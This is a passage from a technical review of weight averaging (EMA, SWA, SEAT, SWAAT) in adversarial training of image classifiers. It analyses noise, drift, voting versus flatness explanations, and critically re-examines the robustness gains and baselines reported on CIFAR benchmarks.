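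To keep the same memory with one update per epoch, τ has to fall from 0.9995 to about 0.83, which is 0.9995³⁸³. If the noise is fast (a = 0.9), averaging every step leaves 0.5% of the variance in the model, and averaging once per epoch leaves about 10%. If the noise is slow (a = 0.999), the model's figures are 33% and 34%. The similar curves could mean that most of the noise that matters is slow, or that removing the last 10% hardly affects accuracy.

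### Why averaging only delays a drift

Weights can also drift, which means that they keep moving in one direction. Suppose that a weight moves by v at every step, so that θₜ = vt. The EMA is then:

θ′ₜ = (1 − τ) · (vt + τv(t − 1) + τ²v(t − 2) + …) = v · (t − τ/(1 − τ))

When a raw weight drifts at a constant rate, its average settles, after an initial period, into following it with a lag of τ/(1 − τ) steps. The lag is 99 steps for τ = 0.99 and 1,999 steps, or 5.2 epochs, for τ = 0.9995. Because the lag stays constant, the average moves as fast as the raw weight. If the drift is harmful, averaging only delays the harm, unless training ends or the drift stops before the average reaches the harmful values.

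The average also lags behind useful progress, so choosing τ is a compromise between noise and lag. Wang and Wang chose an EMA because an equal mean over a window lags by half the window's width. But in this model, if the noise at different steps is independent, an equal mean and an EMA that both lag by L steps leave the same share of the variance, 1/(2L + 1). The EMA's practical advantage is that it needs less storage, since an equal mean over a moving window requires storing every state in the window.

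SWAAT handles drift differently because it copies the average back into the raw weights. Each copy undoes part of the latest change to the weights, whether harmful or useful.

The EMA can lag behind the raw weights in single-step adversarial training, where a network can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Pan examined 11 benchmark runs on CIFAR-10 in which the raw weights collapsed in this way. In four of them, the EMA also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other seven, it had not collapsed when training ended at epoch 100. On CIFAR-100, the EMA collapsed in all nine runs for which the published curves allowed a comparison, 1 to 29 epochs after the raw weights.

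The decay rate in these runs was 0.9995, for which the model predicts a lag of 5.2 epochs. The actual delays varied widely, which is not surprising because the model assumes a steady drift in one weight rather than a sudden collapse. Pan suggests that the direction of movement matters. Movements without a consistent direction mostly cancel out in the average, whereas in the simplest form of single-step training the weights keep drifting one way and pull the average with them.

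### Averaging in convex problems

Izmailov and colleagues trace the idea of averaging an optimizer's steps to work by Ruppert in 1988 and by Polyak and Juditsky in 1992. Polyak and Juditsky proved that averaging the states visited by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives the best possible convergence rate among stochastic gradient methods.

Their proof requires a convex loss, meaning that the loss at any point between two sets of weights is no higher than the straight line between their losses. The loss of the averaged weights is then never higher than the average of the losses. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, so averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad one. Izmailov and colleagues argue, however, that the loss is approximately convex along the path SGD takes.

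They also give a geometric reason why an average might beat every individual state. Under strong simplifying assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate behaves like random sampling from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the minimum. With millions of weights, nearly every sample lies at about the same distance from the centre, because each weight is off by a little and the errors add up. A longer run would produce more samples at that distance but practically none near the centre. The mean of k independent samples is about √k times closer to the centre.

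This supports the bolder claim behind SEAT, that a combination of checkpoints can be better than any single one. But it assumes that the minimum of the training loss is the right target, which is doubtful in adversarial training because robust accuracy on test images falls while the training loss is still decreasing.

### Averaging in games

Averaging also has a long history in game theory, where one player tries to increase a quantity that the other tries to decrease. The objective of adversarial training has this min-max form, which suggests, but does not show, that averaging helps for the same reason.

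The standard example is min over x, max over y of xy. One player chooses x to make the product small, the other chooses y to make it large, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take small gradient steps of size η at the same time, the updates are:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ

When both players update simultaneously, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so they spiral away from the solution. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that this happens from any non-zero starting point. Averaging their positions does not fix this, because the spiral keeps growing. If the players instead take turns, with y responding to the new x, they circle the solution without approaching it. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that the average of all their positions then converges to the solution.

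The pattern in this simple example is common. According to *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020), most known results of this kind show only that the average over time reaches the solution, while the last state often cycles or diverges.

Even in the simple game, an EMA does not converge, because its memory is limited. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (2018) shows that it only makes the circles smaller. For example, with η = 0.1 and players who take turns, one trip around the circle takes about 63 steps, and an EMA with τ = 0.99 keeps moving in a circle about a tenth as large.

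Adversarial training differs from the game, where y carries over between steps and changes only a little each time, so each player always responds to a position the other is about to leave. In adversarial training, the attack starts from a new random point for every batch and takes ten steps against the current weights. Gowal and colleagues then treat the resulting perturbation as a constant when they compute the weight update. The weights therefore roughly follow the slope of a single function, the loss under the strongest attack that PGD can find.

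The same change removes the circling from the simple game. Suppose y must stay between −1 and 1, and the second player picks the best y at every step. That player picks 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so the product is always |x|. The first player then moves x straight towards zero, and x ends up jumping back and forth across zero by one step length. Averaging can still help with these jumps, but as a way to reduce noise.

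Some fast methods are closer to the game. For example, FGSM-PGI, which Pan and Yao describe, starts each attack from gradient information accumulated over earlier steps. The guarantee for averages still would not apply, because it requires convexity and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

Averaging weights can also help in real games. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) trained agents through self-play on small games such as Kuhn poker, a simplified version of the game. Their method keeps an EMA of the agent's weights and discourages the agent from straying far from it. The agent with averaged weights was often harder to exploit than the one with the final weights.

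### Who used averaging first in adversarial training

Izmailov and colleagues published SWA in March 2018, but only for ordinary training. Hwang and colleagues released the first version of SWAAT in September 2020. A month later, Gowal and colleagues, apparently unaware of SWAAT, wrote that as far as they knew, nobody had studied how weight averaging affects robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues built on the technique in 2021, and SEAT followed in 2022.

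SEAT's averaging rule was not new. Gowal and colleagues had already used the same EMA update after every step, and the SWAAT pseudocode included a similar warm-up. Wang and Wang contributed more by analyzing how averaging depends on the learning rate and differs from a prediction ensemble.

Developers of large language models now average weights too, and call it checkpoint merging. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model whose released base version is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, saved 25 steps apart. The report says that such merging consistently gave a stronger model than any of the individual checkpoints merged.

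## Why an average can be more robust than the states it combines

Averaging removes jitter from the weights, but researchers disagree about why the resulting network resists attacks better than the networks it combines. One explanation is that the average approximates a vote among earlier states, which make different mistakes, with less computation. Another is that averaging moves the weights into a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Gowal and colleagues mentioned both explanations in a single sentence in 2020. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) says it remains unclear why averaging the weights of several networks works so well.

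### What earlier states get right

The main evidence for the voting explanation comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, who compared three snapshots of one adversarial training run on CIFAR-10. They trained a Wide ResNet with CutMix, which replaces a patch of each training image with a patch from another image. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning-rate cut instead of falling, so the snapshots had roughly the same robust accuracy. But they failed on different images. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot got an average of 888 wrong that the other two both got right.

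Disagreement of this kind can make a vote better than its members, but it doesn't have to. Suppose three classifiers are each right on six of ten images, and the vote is right when at least two of them are. The result depends on how their correct answers overlap:

| Pattern | A is right on | B is right on | C is right on | Correlation between any two | The vote is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
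| Lone mistakes | 1–6 | 1–3, 7–9 | 4–9 | −0.25 | 9 of 10 |
| Lone correct answers | 1–6 | 1–4, 7–8 | 1–4, 9–10 | 0.17 | 4 of 10 |
| Identical classifiers | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1 | 6 of 10 |

A majority vote among three classifiers corrects a mistake that only one of them makes, but also discards a correct answer that only one gives. If each classifier is right 60% of the time and they err independently, lone mistakes are more common than lone correct answers, and the vote is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%.

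Correlated errors shrink this gain. Suppose all three classifiers share one answer on a fraction ρ of the images and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two of them is then ρ, and the vote's accuracy is 64.8% minus 4.8ρ points. At ρ = 0.5 that is 62.4%, and at ρ = 1 the vote is no better than one classifier. Even with 101 classifiers, the vote would be right only about 79% of the time at ρ = 0.5, compared with about 98% if they were independent. States from one run are bound to be correlated because each is a small modification of the last, and they grow more alike late in training.

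With three voters, the number of images a vote gains over the average member equals the lone mistakes per member minus the lone correct answers per member. This difference is 3 − 0 in the table's best pattern and 0 − 2 in its worst. Rebuffi and colleagues report the 888 lone mistakes but not the lone correct answers, so their count isn't enough to calculate how much a vote among the three snapshots would gain.

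Voting might not gain much. In the same study, a single CutMix network without weight averaging had about 52.5% robust accuracy. With three independent classifiers of that accuracy, the other two would outvote each one on about 1,310 of its mistakes and 1,184 of its correct answers per 10,000 images, so the vote would gain only 1.3 points.

### Why votes gain more under attack

Real ensembles did better than this calculation suggests. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two CutMix networks independently and averaged their outputs, which raised robust accuracy by 3.82 points to 56.35% against a strong mix of attacks that included parts of AutoAttack. An ensemble of two networks trained with ordinary shifts and crops reached 55.69%.

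Rebuffi and colleagues compare the ensemble's 55.69% with 54.44% for a single network, but elsewhere they give 54.44% as the score of a network with averaged weights. Without averaging, that network scored 53.66%. The ensemble therefore gained 1.25 points if its members were weight averages, or 2.03 points if they were not.

Averaging outputs has two advantages over counting labels. It takes account of confidence, so a network that gives the right answer a high probability can outweigh one that slightly favors a wrong answer. It also makes the attacker's task harder, because one altered image has to fool the combined output, and two networks may each be vulnerable on a picture of a cat but to different perturbations.

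For the loss, though not for accuracy, a short argument turns this into a guarantee. Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This function is convex, so the loss of an averaged probability is never higher than the average of the separate losses. If two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The averaged probability is 0.5, and its loss is 0.69. Under attack, the chain continues:

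max over δ of the ensemble's loss ≤ max over δ of the members' average loss ≤ average of each member's own max over δ

The last step holds because each member's loss may reach its maximum at a different δ, while the ensemble applies the same δ to all members. An ensemble that averages probabilities therefore has a robust loss no higher than the average of its members' robust losses. Its best member may still have a lower loss than the ensemble, as the network with a loss of 0.11 does here.

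### Does averaging work best when states disagree?

An ensemble of two independent runs shows that combining outputs helps, but it doesn't show that averaging weights works the same way. Rebuffi and colleagues looked for a connection between the two by asking when weight averaging helps most. They expected the largest gains when successive states were equally robust but made different mistakes, because the average would then combine varied states without including bad ones.

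Some of their results fit this explanation. Averaging raised robust accuracy from about 52.5% to 57.50% for the network trained with CutMix, but only from 53.66% to 54.44% for the one trained with ordinary shifts and crops. The averaged CutMix network also beat the vote of two independent CutMix networks. MixUp, which blends pairs of whole images, produced weaker individual states than ordinary cropping did, but the averaged MixUp network was more robust than the averaged cropping network.

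Another of their results fits this hypothesis poorly. When the training images were not augmented, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, the largest gain of the three. Overfitting is probably worst in that setting, so the states should have been the least suitable for combining. Perhaps averaging mainly removed noise there, or made it easier to select a good checkpoint around a brief peak in robust accuracy.

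Rebuffi and colleagues also varied the decay rate of the average. With CutMix, a longer memory always improved robustness. With ordinary cropping, robustness peaked at a decay rate of 0.9925, which gives a memory of about 133 steps, or 1.4 epochs at their usual batch size of 512. They attribute the drop at higher rates to overfitting, since a longer memory adds variety but also includes more states of poor quality. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from voting or from noise reduction. A longer memory also removes more jitter, which could by itself explain the CutMix results.

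### Snapshot ensembles from ordinary training

A snapshot ensemble saves several states from one training run and averages their outputs. Training it takes no more compute than training one network, but using it requires storing every snapshot and running each one to classify an image. If disagreement between states were enough to make the ensemble robust, adversarial training might be unnecessary.

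In *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble*, Wang (2021) trains a small network on unaltered images and averages the outputs of its states from the last few training steps. Wang reports that this improves accuracy under attack by 5 to 30% over regular training, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget.

The attacks were too weak to support much confidence in these gains. Wang's default settings used either a single gradient step or PGD with two steps and no random start. Averaging outputs may make the gradient less useful to such a short search while leaving adversarial perturbations that a longer search would find. Even 20-step PGD can overstate robustness, as GAIRAT's results showed.

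The details also suggest that the ensemble was smoothing noise rather than combining models that had learned different things. States a few steps apart have had little time to learn anything different. Changing the number of snapshots had a negligible effect, although an ensemble of varied models should improve as it grows. The gains were larger with momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next, and with higher learning rates, both of which tend to make the weights jitter more.

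### From votes to averaged weights

Averaging the weights of several states can approximate averaging their predictions if the states are close enough together. Izmailov and colleagues showed this in 2018 for averages that count every state equally, and Wang and Wang extended it to averages that count some states more than others in Proposition 1 of the SEAT paper.

Take one image and one class, and write f(θ) for the output that the weights θ give to that class. Let the vote be Σβₜf(θₜ), where the coefficients βₜ add up to 1, and let θ′ be the averaged weights. If f is smooth, a Taylor expansion around θ′ approximates the output of each state:

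f(θₜ) = f(θ′) + (θₜ − θ′) · ∇f(θ′) + terms of second order and higher

The gradient ∇f(θ′) records how the output responds to a small change in each weight. The second-order terms depend on how that response itself changes, and they shrink with the square of the distance between θₜ and θ′. Multiplying each line by βₜ, adding them up and subtracting f(θ′) gives:

Σβₜf(θₜ) − f(θ′) = ( Σβₜ(θₜ − θ′) ) · ∇f(θ′) + terms of second order and higher

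The coefficients sum to 1, so the bracket equals Σβₜθₜ − θ′, which is zero if the weight average uses the same coefficients as the vote. The remaining terms are of second order, whereas the outputs of individual states usually differ from one another at first order.

In a network with one weight θ and output f(θ) = θ², states at 0.9 and 1.1 give outputs of 0.81 and 1.21, which are 0.40 apart. An equal vote over these outputs gives 1.01 and the averaged weight gives 1.00, a difference of 0.01. If the states move to 0.95 and 1.05, the distance between their outputs halves to 0.20, but the difference between the vote and the averaged weight's output falls by three quarters to 0.0025.

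The first-order term returns if the weight average and the vote use different coefficients. If the states are at 0.9 and 1.1, and the vote still counts them equally but the weight average gives the later state a 90% share, the averaged weight is 1.08. Its output is 1.17, far from the vote's 1.01.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the approximation on an ordinary CIFAR-100 network. They used Fast Geometric Ensembling, which collects nearby states from one run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, and then averages their outputs. Consecutive states gave the same label to at most 87.33% of the test images, while the weight average and the output average agreed on 95.26%. The class probabilities differed by 0.126 on average between consecutive states, and by 0.079 between the weight average and the output average.

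The weight average agreed with the vote more often than the states agreed with each other, but it still differed from the vote on almost 5% of images. That is more than the typical gain from averaging in adversarial training, so the difference could matter a good deal for robustness. The test also involved neither adversarial training nor attacks.

Izmailov and colleagues found nearly equal accuracy when they compared SWA, their equal-mean method, with ensembles of 6 to 12 networks and gave both methods the same number of training epochs. The ensembles were 0.07 to 0.81 points more accurate on CIFAR-100 across three network designs, while SWA was about 0.1 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. The comparison is not exact because the methods used different learning-rate schedules, but weight averaging apparently provides most of the accuracy gain of an ensemble in ordinary training.

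Rebuffi and colleagues justify the same step differently. They argue that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, and that weight averaging and voting are equivalent for a linear function. But in this field "locally linear" usually describes how the output responds to changes in the image, while the argument requires linearity in the weights. A network can be nearly linear in the image and still strongly curved in the weights. The Taylor argument is safer because it only requires the states to be close together and the output to be smooth.

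Weight averaging depends on the weights being close to each other. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the accuracy of their averaged networks drop just after the learning-rate cut, which they attribute to averaging very different weights. Averaging independently trained networks is even riskier, because two networks can store the same feature in different places. Voting avoids this problem because it combines only the networks' outputs.

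### What SEAT's theorem establishes

Wang and Wang use the expansion to argue nearly the opposite of what Rebuffi and colleagues argue. They want the weight average to differ from a vote, because they think a vote suffers when the late states become too similar. Their Theorem 1 states that the difference between the vote and SEAT is second-order if and only if the vote gives each state the same share as SEAT's exponential moving average does. They conclude that SEAT can hardly approximate the averaged prediction of past networks.

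The "if" part follows directly from the expansion. If the states with substantial coefficients lie close together, a vote that uses SEAT's coefficients will be close to SEAT, which counts in favour of Rebuffi and colleagues.

The "only if" part is false as stated, because Wang and Wang assume only that all the states are different. Suppose a network has one weight and passes through the states 0, 1 and 2. Coefficients of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 give an averaged weight of 1, and so do coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first-order term vanishes for both sets.

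The error is in the induction step of the proof. Wang and Wang start from an equality between two sums over k + 1 states and cancel the first k terms on each side, but equality of the full sums doesn't guarantee that those terms are equal.

The theorem holds under the stronger assumption that no state is a combination of the others with coefficients, possibly negative, that add up to 1. A run with about 47,000 states and millions of weights probably satisfies this. But neighbouring states are so close together that quite different coefficients can give almost the same average, so it matters little in practice whether the coefficients are exactly unique.

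Even the repaired theorem would not show which classifier is more robust. The first-order term can raise or lower the score of the correct class, and its sign may change from one image to the next. If the vote weights every network in the run equally, much of the difference comes from including barely trained networks, which are also too far from the average for the Taylor expansion to be reliable. Wang and Wang seem aware of this gap, because they use plots of the loss to check whether the difference is benign.

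### The flatness explanation

Researchers often describe the loss as a landscape, with a height for every possible set of weights. Flat regions should help on new images because the landscapes for training and test images have similar shapes but are shifted relative to each other, and a shift changes the loss less where the landscape is flat.

Suppose the training loss for a single weight is flat between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside that range. States at −0.9 and 0.9 both have a low training loss. If the test loss has the same shape but is shifted 0.3 to the left, its flat part runs from −1.3 to 0.7, so the state at 0.9 is on the steep slope while the average, at 0, is still in the flat part. If the loss were quadratic, its curvature would be the same everywhere, so the average would be more central than the states but not in a flatter region.

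Researchers usually measure flatness by picking a random direction d, moving the weights to θ + αd for increasing α, and recording how quickly the loss rises. For a robust network, they use the loss on attacked images. Izmailov and colleagues did this in ordinary training with ten random directions and found that both the training loss and the test error rose more slowly around averaged weights than around the final weights of standard training. Along the line joining the two, the final weights lay near the edge of a wide flat region, next to a steep rise. The averaged weights often had a slightly higher training loss but a clearly lower test error, as expected if the loss landscape shifts between training and test data.

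Broader evidence also links flatness to generalization. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) cites a large experiment that compared 40 measures of a network's complexity. The measures based on the loss landscape had the highest correlation with generalization error, the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

The evidence for averaged weights in adversarial training is weaker. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined SWA with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities as well as from the labels. Chen and colleagues used SWA to find flatter minima, according to *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023). Across five datasets, the combination improved robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03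 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points. These gains come from averaging and distillation together, so they don't isolate the effect of flatter weights.

In their code repository, Chen and colleagues also present their flatness result under the heading "Flattening the rugged input space". Flatness in input space means that the loss barely changes when the image, rather than the weights, changes slightly. A network with this property is robust almost by definition, so this flatness describes the improvement but doesn't explain it.

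Wang and Wang plotted how the loss on CIFAR-10 test data changed as they varied the weights of three ResNet-18 networks: the best individual network, SEAT, and a version of SEAT that performed worse because its learning rate fell in sudden steps. SEAT's loss surface was smooth, the weaker version's was much steeper, and the individual network's was slightly steeper still. Robustness followed the same order, with AutoAttack accuracies of 51.30% for SEAT, 45.85% for the weaker version and 44.37% for plain adversarial training.

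These plots are weak evidence. They cover only three networks, and the learning-rate schedule changed as well as the averaging. The values on the vertical axis are also about 36 orders of magnitude away from any normal cross-entropy loss, which would be about 2.3 for a network guessing evenly among ten classes. The plots were probably drawn or labelled wrongly, and at best they support a comparison of shapes.

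### Objections to flatness as a cause

Flatness depends on a network's particular weights, not only on the function they compute. A network that multiplies its input by a weight of 1 and then by another weight of 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 10 and 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output by 10% in the first network but doubles it in the other. The network with weights of 10 and 0.1 is therefore much sharper if sharpness is measured by how much the output changes when the weights move a fixed distance, even though both networks are equally robust.

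Filter normalization reduces this problem by scaling the random direction to match the size of the weights in each filter (a group of weights that detects one pattern). In the example, the small weight would then receive a proportionally small change. This helps with rescaling, but it doesn't show that flatness causes anything. Izmailov and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Dinh and colleagues that all known definitions of sharpness are unsatisfactory and cannot explain generalization on their own. They also cite Chaudhari and colleagues, whose Entropy-SGD method seeks wide valleys. It found wider valleys than standard training did, but the resulting networks performed only about as well on new data as those from standard training.

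Random directions can also miss one that lowers the error. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiment, test error rose in every random direction away from the final weights but fell in the direction of the averaged weights. With millions of weights, ten random directions have almost no chance of coming close to that one.

The most relevant evidence that flatness itself improves robustness is still Yan and colleagues' result with SAM, an optimizer that seeks flat regions. SAM made a Wide ResNet more robust without combining any states. But it changes the whole course of training, so flatness may not be the only reason for the gain.

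### How to tell the two explanations apart

Voting and flatness are hard to separate because, for nearby states, disagreement and curvature are partly the same thing. Keep one image and one perturbation fixed, and write the loss as L(θ) = ℓ(f(θ)), where f is now a single output. Let Δₜ = θₜ − θ′ be the distance of each state from an average that uses the coefficients βₜ. The first-order terms cancel as before, which leaves approximately:

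Σβₜ L(θₜ) − L(θ′) ≈ ½ ℓ″ · Σβₜ(Δₜ · ∇f)² + ½ ℓ′ · Σβₜ Δₜᵀ(∇²f)Δₜ

The left side is how far the loss of the averaged weights falls below the average loss of the states. On the right, ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the output. The ℓ″ term measures how much the states' outputs disagree, and it is what a vote would gain over its average member. The ℓ′ term comes from the second-order difference between the vote and the weight average.

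The whole right side is also the curvature of the loss multiplied by the spread of the states, so averaging would gain nothing if the loss didn't curve between them. In this approximation, the same gain can be described as disagreement between voting states, as the average sitting lower in a valley than the states on its sides, or as the removal of noise from the weights. The only separate prediction of the flatness explanation is that the average lies in a *flatter* place than the states and therefore loses less when the landscape shifts.

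An experiment could test this by comparing a vote with a weight average that uses the same states and coefficients. Researchers would save, say, twenty states from one adversarial training run, average their weights, and recompute the batch-normalization statistics. For the vote, they would average the states' output probabilities. They would then attack both combined classifiers directly with AutoAttack. If the vote were as robust as the weight average, little would be left for flatness to explain. If the weight average were clearly more robust, it would have some advantage that voting cannot provide.

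The existing comparisons differ from this in important ways. Izmailov and colleagues used ordinary training, and Wang and Wang compared SEAT with votes among separately trained networks, not among states of the same run.

The test would be more decisive if it included a single network trained with SAM until its loss is as flat as the weight average's. If flatness explains the average's robustness, this network should be about as robust. It would also help to repeat the comparison with groups of states that are equally robust individually but disagree to different degrees, such as states ten steps apart and states several epochs apart. Under the voting explanation, the gain should grow with disagreement even when the averages are equally flat.

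## How much robustness averaging adds

On CIFAR-10, averaging the weights raises robust accuracy by about 6 points over the final checkpoint of a plain adversarial training run, but usually by only 0.5 to 1.5 points over the run's best checkpoint. Most of the large reported gains therefore come from avoiding robust overfitting, which selecting the best checkpoint also does.

### The largest reported gains

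Wang and Wang trained each network five times, for 120 epochs each time, and Pan and Yao trained each of theirs three times, for 100 epochs each time. Both teams compared a plainly trained network with one whose weights are an EMA. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Team | Dataset and network | Plain | Averaged | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.37% | 51.30% | 6.93 | −0.62 |
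| Wang and Wang | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 48.17% | 55.67% | 7.50 | −0.88 |
| Wang and Wang | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.91% | 27.87% | 3.96 | −3.82 |
| Pan and Yao | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.33% | 50.49% | 6.16 | −2.99 |
| Pan and Yao | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 21.44% | 26.90% | 5.46 | −1.49 |
| Pan and Yao | Tiny-ImageNet, variant of ResNet-18 | 17.04% | 19.77% | 2.73 | −3.30 |

Gains of this size are not due to chance, because the standard deviation between repeated runs was less than half a point. The choice of attack affects the measured gain more than variation between runs does. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao's gain is 7.86 points under 50-step PGD and 6.16 under AutoAttack. Wang and Wang's gain on ResNet-18 is also larger under 20-step PGD (7.73 points) than under AutoAttack.

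The SEAT figures are not precise to the two decimal places reported. Accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than accuracy under any one of the attacks that make it up, yet Wang and Wang report 51.30% for SEAT under AutoAttack and 50.88% under one of those attacks, a version of PGD that targets particular wrong classes. For the plain network on CIFAR-100, the figures are 23.91% and 21.98%. Perhaps they ran the separate attacks on different networks or with different settings.

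The plain Wide ResNet has the same problem. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) lists a plain Wide ResNet with exactly the same clean and PGD accuracy as in the SEAT paper, but with 46.11% under AutoAttack instead of 48.17%. Both SEAT authors also worked on this later paper, so the lower figure may be a correction, which would raise SEAT's gain on that network from 7.5 to almost 9.6 points.

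Wang and Wang also compared SEAT with prediction ensembles. The best ensemble averaged the outputs of five TRADES networks and reached 49.20% on ResNet-18, about 2 points less than SEAT. However, they counted all five networks equally and trained them with different weights on the robustness penalty, from 1 to 8. A low weight makes a TRADES network much less robust. *Generalist++* reports 40.32% for a ResNet-18 with a weight of 1, while Wang and Wang's TRADES network, with a weight of 6, reached 48.20%. An ensemble of five strong networks might have matched SEAT.

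The gain from averaging does not simply add to the gains from other methods. When Wang and Wang combined SEAT with TRADES, robust accuracy was 49.91%, better than TRADES alone but worse than SEAT alone. Combining SEAT with MART gave 51.70%, only 0.4 points more than SEAT alone, and clean accuracy fell from 83.70% to 78.94%.

### Which checkpoint the plain figures describe

Wang and Wang don't state whether their plain network is the last or the best checkpoint of its run. Their SEAT figures match results they describe as coming from the best checkpoints, so the averaged network is probably a best checkpoint. Their public code page gives commands for training SEAT but none for the plain network, so it doesn't show which checkpoint they used for the plain network.

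Results from other studies can be used for comparison. Pang and colleagues trained a plain ResNet-18 for 110 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports results for a close variant of ResNet-18, using both the selected checkpoint and the final weights.

| Plain network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
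|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, selected checkpoint | 82.52% | 48.51% |
| *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, selected checkpoint | 81.33% | 48.02% |
| Wang and Wang, checkpoint not stated | 84.32% | 44.37% |
| Pan and Yao, checkpoint unclear | 85.35% | 44.33% |
| *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, last state | 84.40% | 42.48% |

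The plain networks in Wang and Wang and in Pan and Yao look more like last states than selected checkpoints. Their clean accuracy is high and their robust accuracy is about 4 points below that of the selected networks, as one would expect after robust overfitting.

This is not proof, because training settings also affect robustness. Pang and colleagues found that slightly changing weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. That is as much as the gain Wang and Wang report for SEAT. For ResNet-18, Wang and Wang used seven times the weight decay that Pang and colleagues used.

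Pan and Yao contradict themselves when describing their benchmark. They write that every method uses weight averaging, label smoothing (training labels that give the correct class a probability below 1) and checkpoint selection. But they also list plain adversarial training and adversarial training with weight averaging as separate methods, which would make no sense if both used averaging.

The memory figures suggest that the plain network did not use weight averaging. On all three datasets, plain training had the lowest peak memory of the 21 methods, 0.08 or 0.09 gigabytes below the next lowest. The averaged version needed about as much memory as the single-step methods that used the least. The simplest explanation is that every method except plain training kept an averaged copy of the weights.

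It is harder to tell whether Pan and Yao selected a checkpoint for the plain network. They say they chose checkpoints by accuracy under ten-step PGD, but their plain network reached only 48.35% on that attack, while Pang and colleagues' selected checkpoint reached 54.13% with the same amount of label smoothing. Pan and Yao lowered the learning rate gradually, which Rice and colleagues had found makes the best checkpoint worse, so a selected checkpoint could also have scored poorly. Still, the network's high clean accuracy makes it more likely that the result came from a late, overfitted checkpoint.

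The choice of baseline also affects the benchmark's conclusions about fast training methods. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods had higher AutoAttack accuracy than plain multi-step training, though one led by only 0.01 points. None beat multi-step training with averaged weights. The fast methods apparently used averaging too, so the comparison with averaged weights is the fair one. Pan and Yao mostly use it in their discussion.

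Selected checkpoints from Pang and colleagues allow a rough correction. Compared with their network trained with the same label smoothing, which reached 48.83% under AutoAttack, Pan and Yao's gain would fall from 6.2 to 1.7 points. Compared with their network trained without label smoothing, which reached 48.51%, SEAT's gain on ResNet-18 would fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points. These comparisons mix different training settings, so they indicate only the likely size of the gains.

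A second problem with SEAT's baseline is that its learning-rate schedule may have differed from SEAT's. For SEAT on ResNet-18, Wang and Wang kept the learning rate at 0.01 until epoch 40, then lowered it linearly to 0.001 at epoch 60 and to 0.0001 at epoch 120. For TRADES and MART, they cut it abruptly, dividing it by ten at epochs 75, 90 and 100. They do not give the schedule for the plain network. If it also had abrupt cuts, the fair comparison is with SEAT under abrupt cuts, which reached 45.85%, only 1.5 points more than plain training. SEAT's lead of about 3 points over TRADES and MART does come from runs with different schedules.

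### Gains over a selected checkpoint

Gowal and colleagues come closest to testing whether an average beats the best single state, because they selected checkpoints the same way with and without averaging. They trained a plain Wide ResNet ten times on CIFAR-10. For each of nine decay rates, they trained two networks with averaging and kept the one that did better on validation images. They repeated the experiment with 500,000 additional images. The table shows robust accuracy for some of the decay rates.

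| Decay rate | CIFAR-10 only | With additional images |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.975 | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.99 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.995 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Gowal and colleagues report a gain of 0.73 points with the additional images. Without them, the gain is 1.41 points at a decay rate of 0.999 and 1.51 points at the best rate. The gain without additional images is convincing because the three highest decay rates gave similar results, all at least 1.3 points above the baseline, whose standard deviation between runs was 0.23 points.

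The gain with additional images is less certain and probably exaggerated, because it is the best of nine noisy results. Six of the nine decay rates did worse than no averaging, and the highest rate lost 1.25 points. Someone who chose a decay rate on CIFAR-10 alone and kept it after adding data could easily have made the network less robust.

Even 1.4 points is a useful gain in this field. In the same experiments without additional images, TRADES improved on plain training by 1.11 points. Enlarging the network from 36 million to 186 million weights added 2.11 points but required far more computation, while averaging requires almost no extra computation.

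Part of the gain may come from making checkpoint selection easier. The plain network peaked only briefly, shortly after the second learning-rate cut, while the averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs. The gain might be slightly smaller if measured against the plain run's true best state rather than the best one tested.

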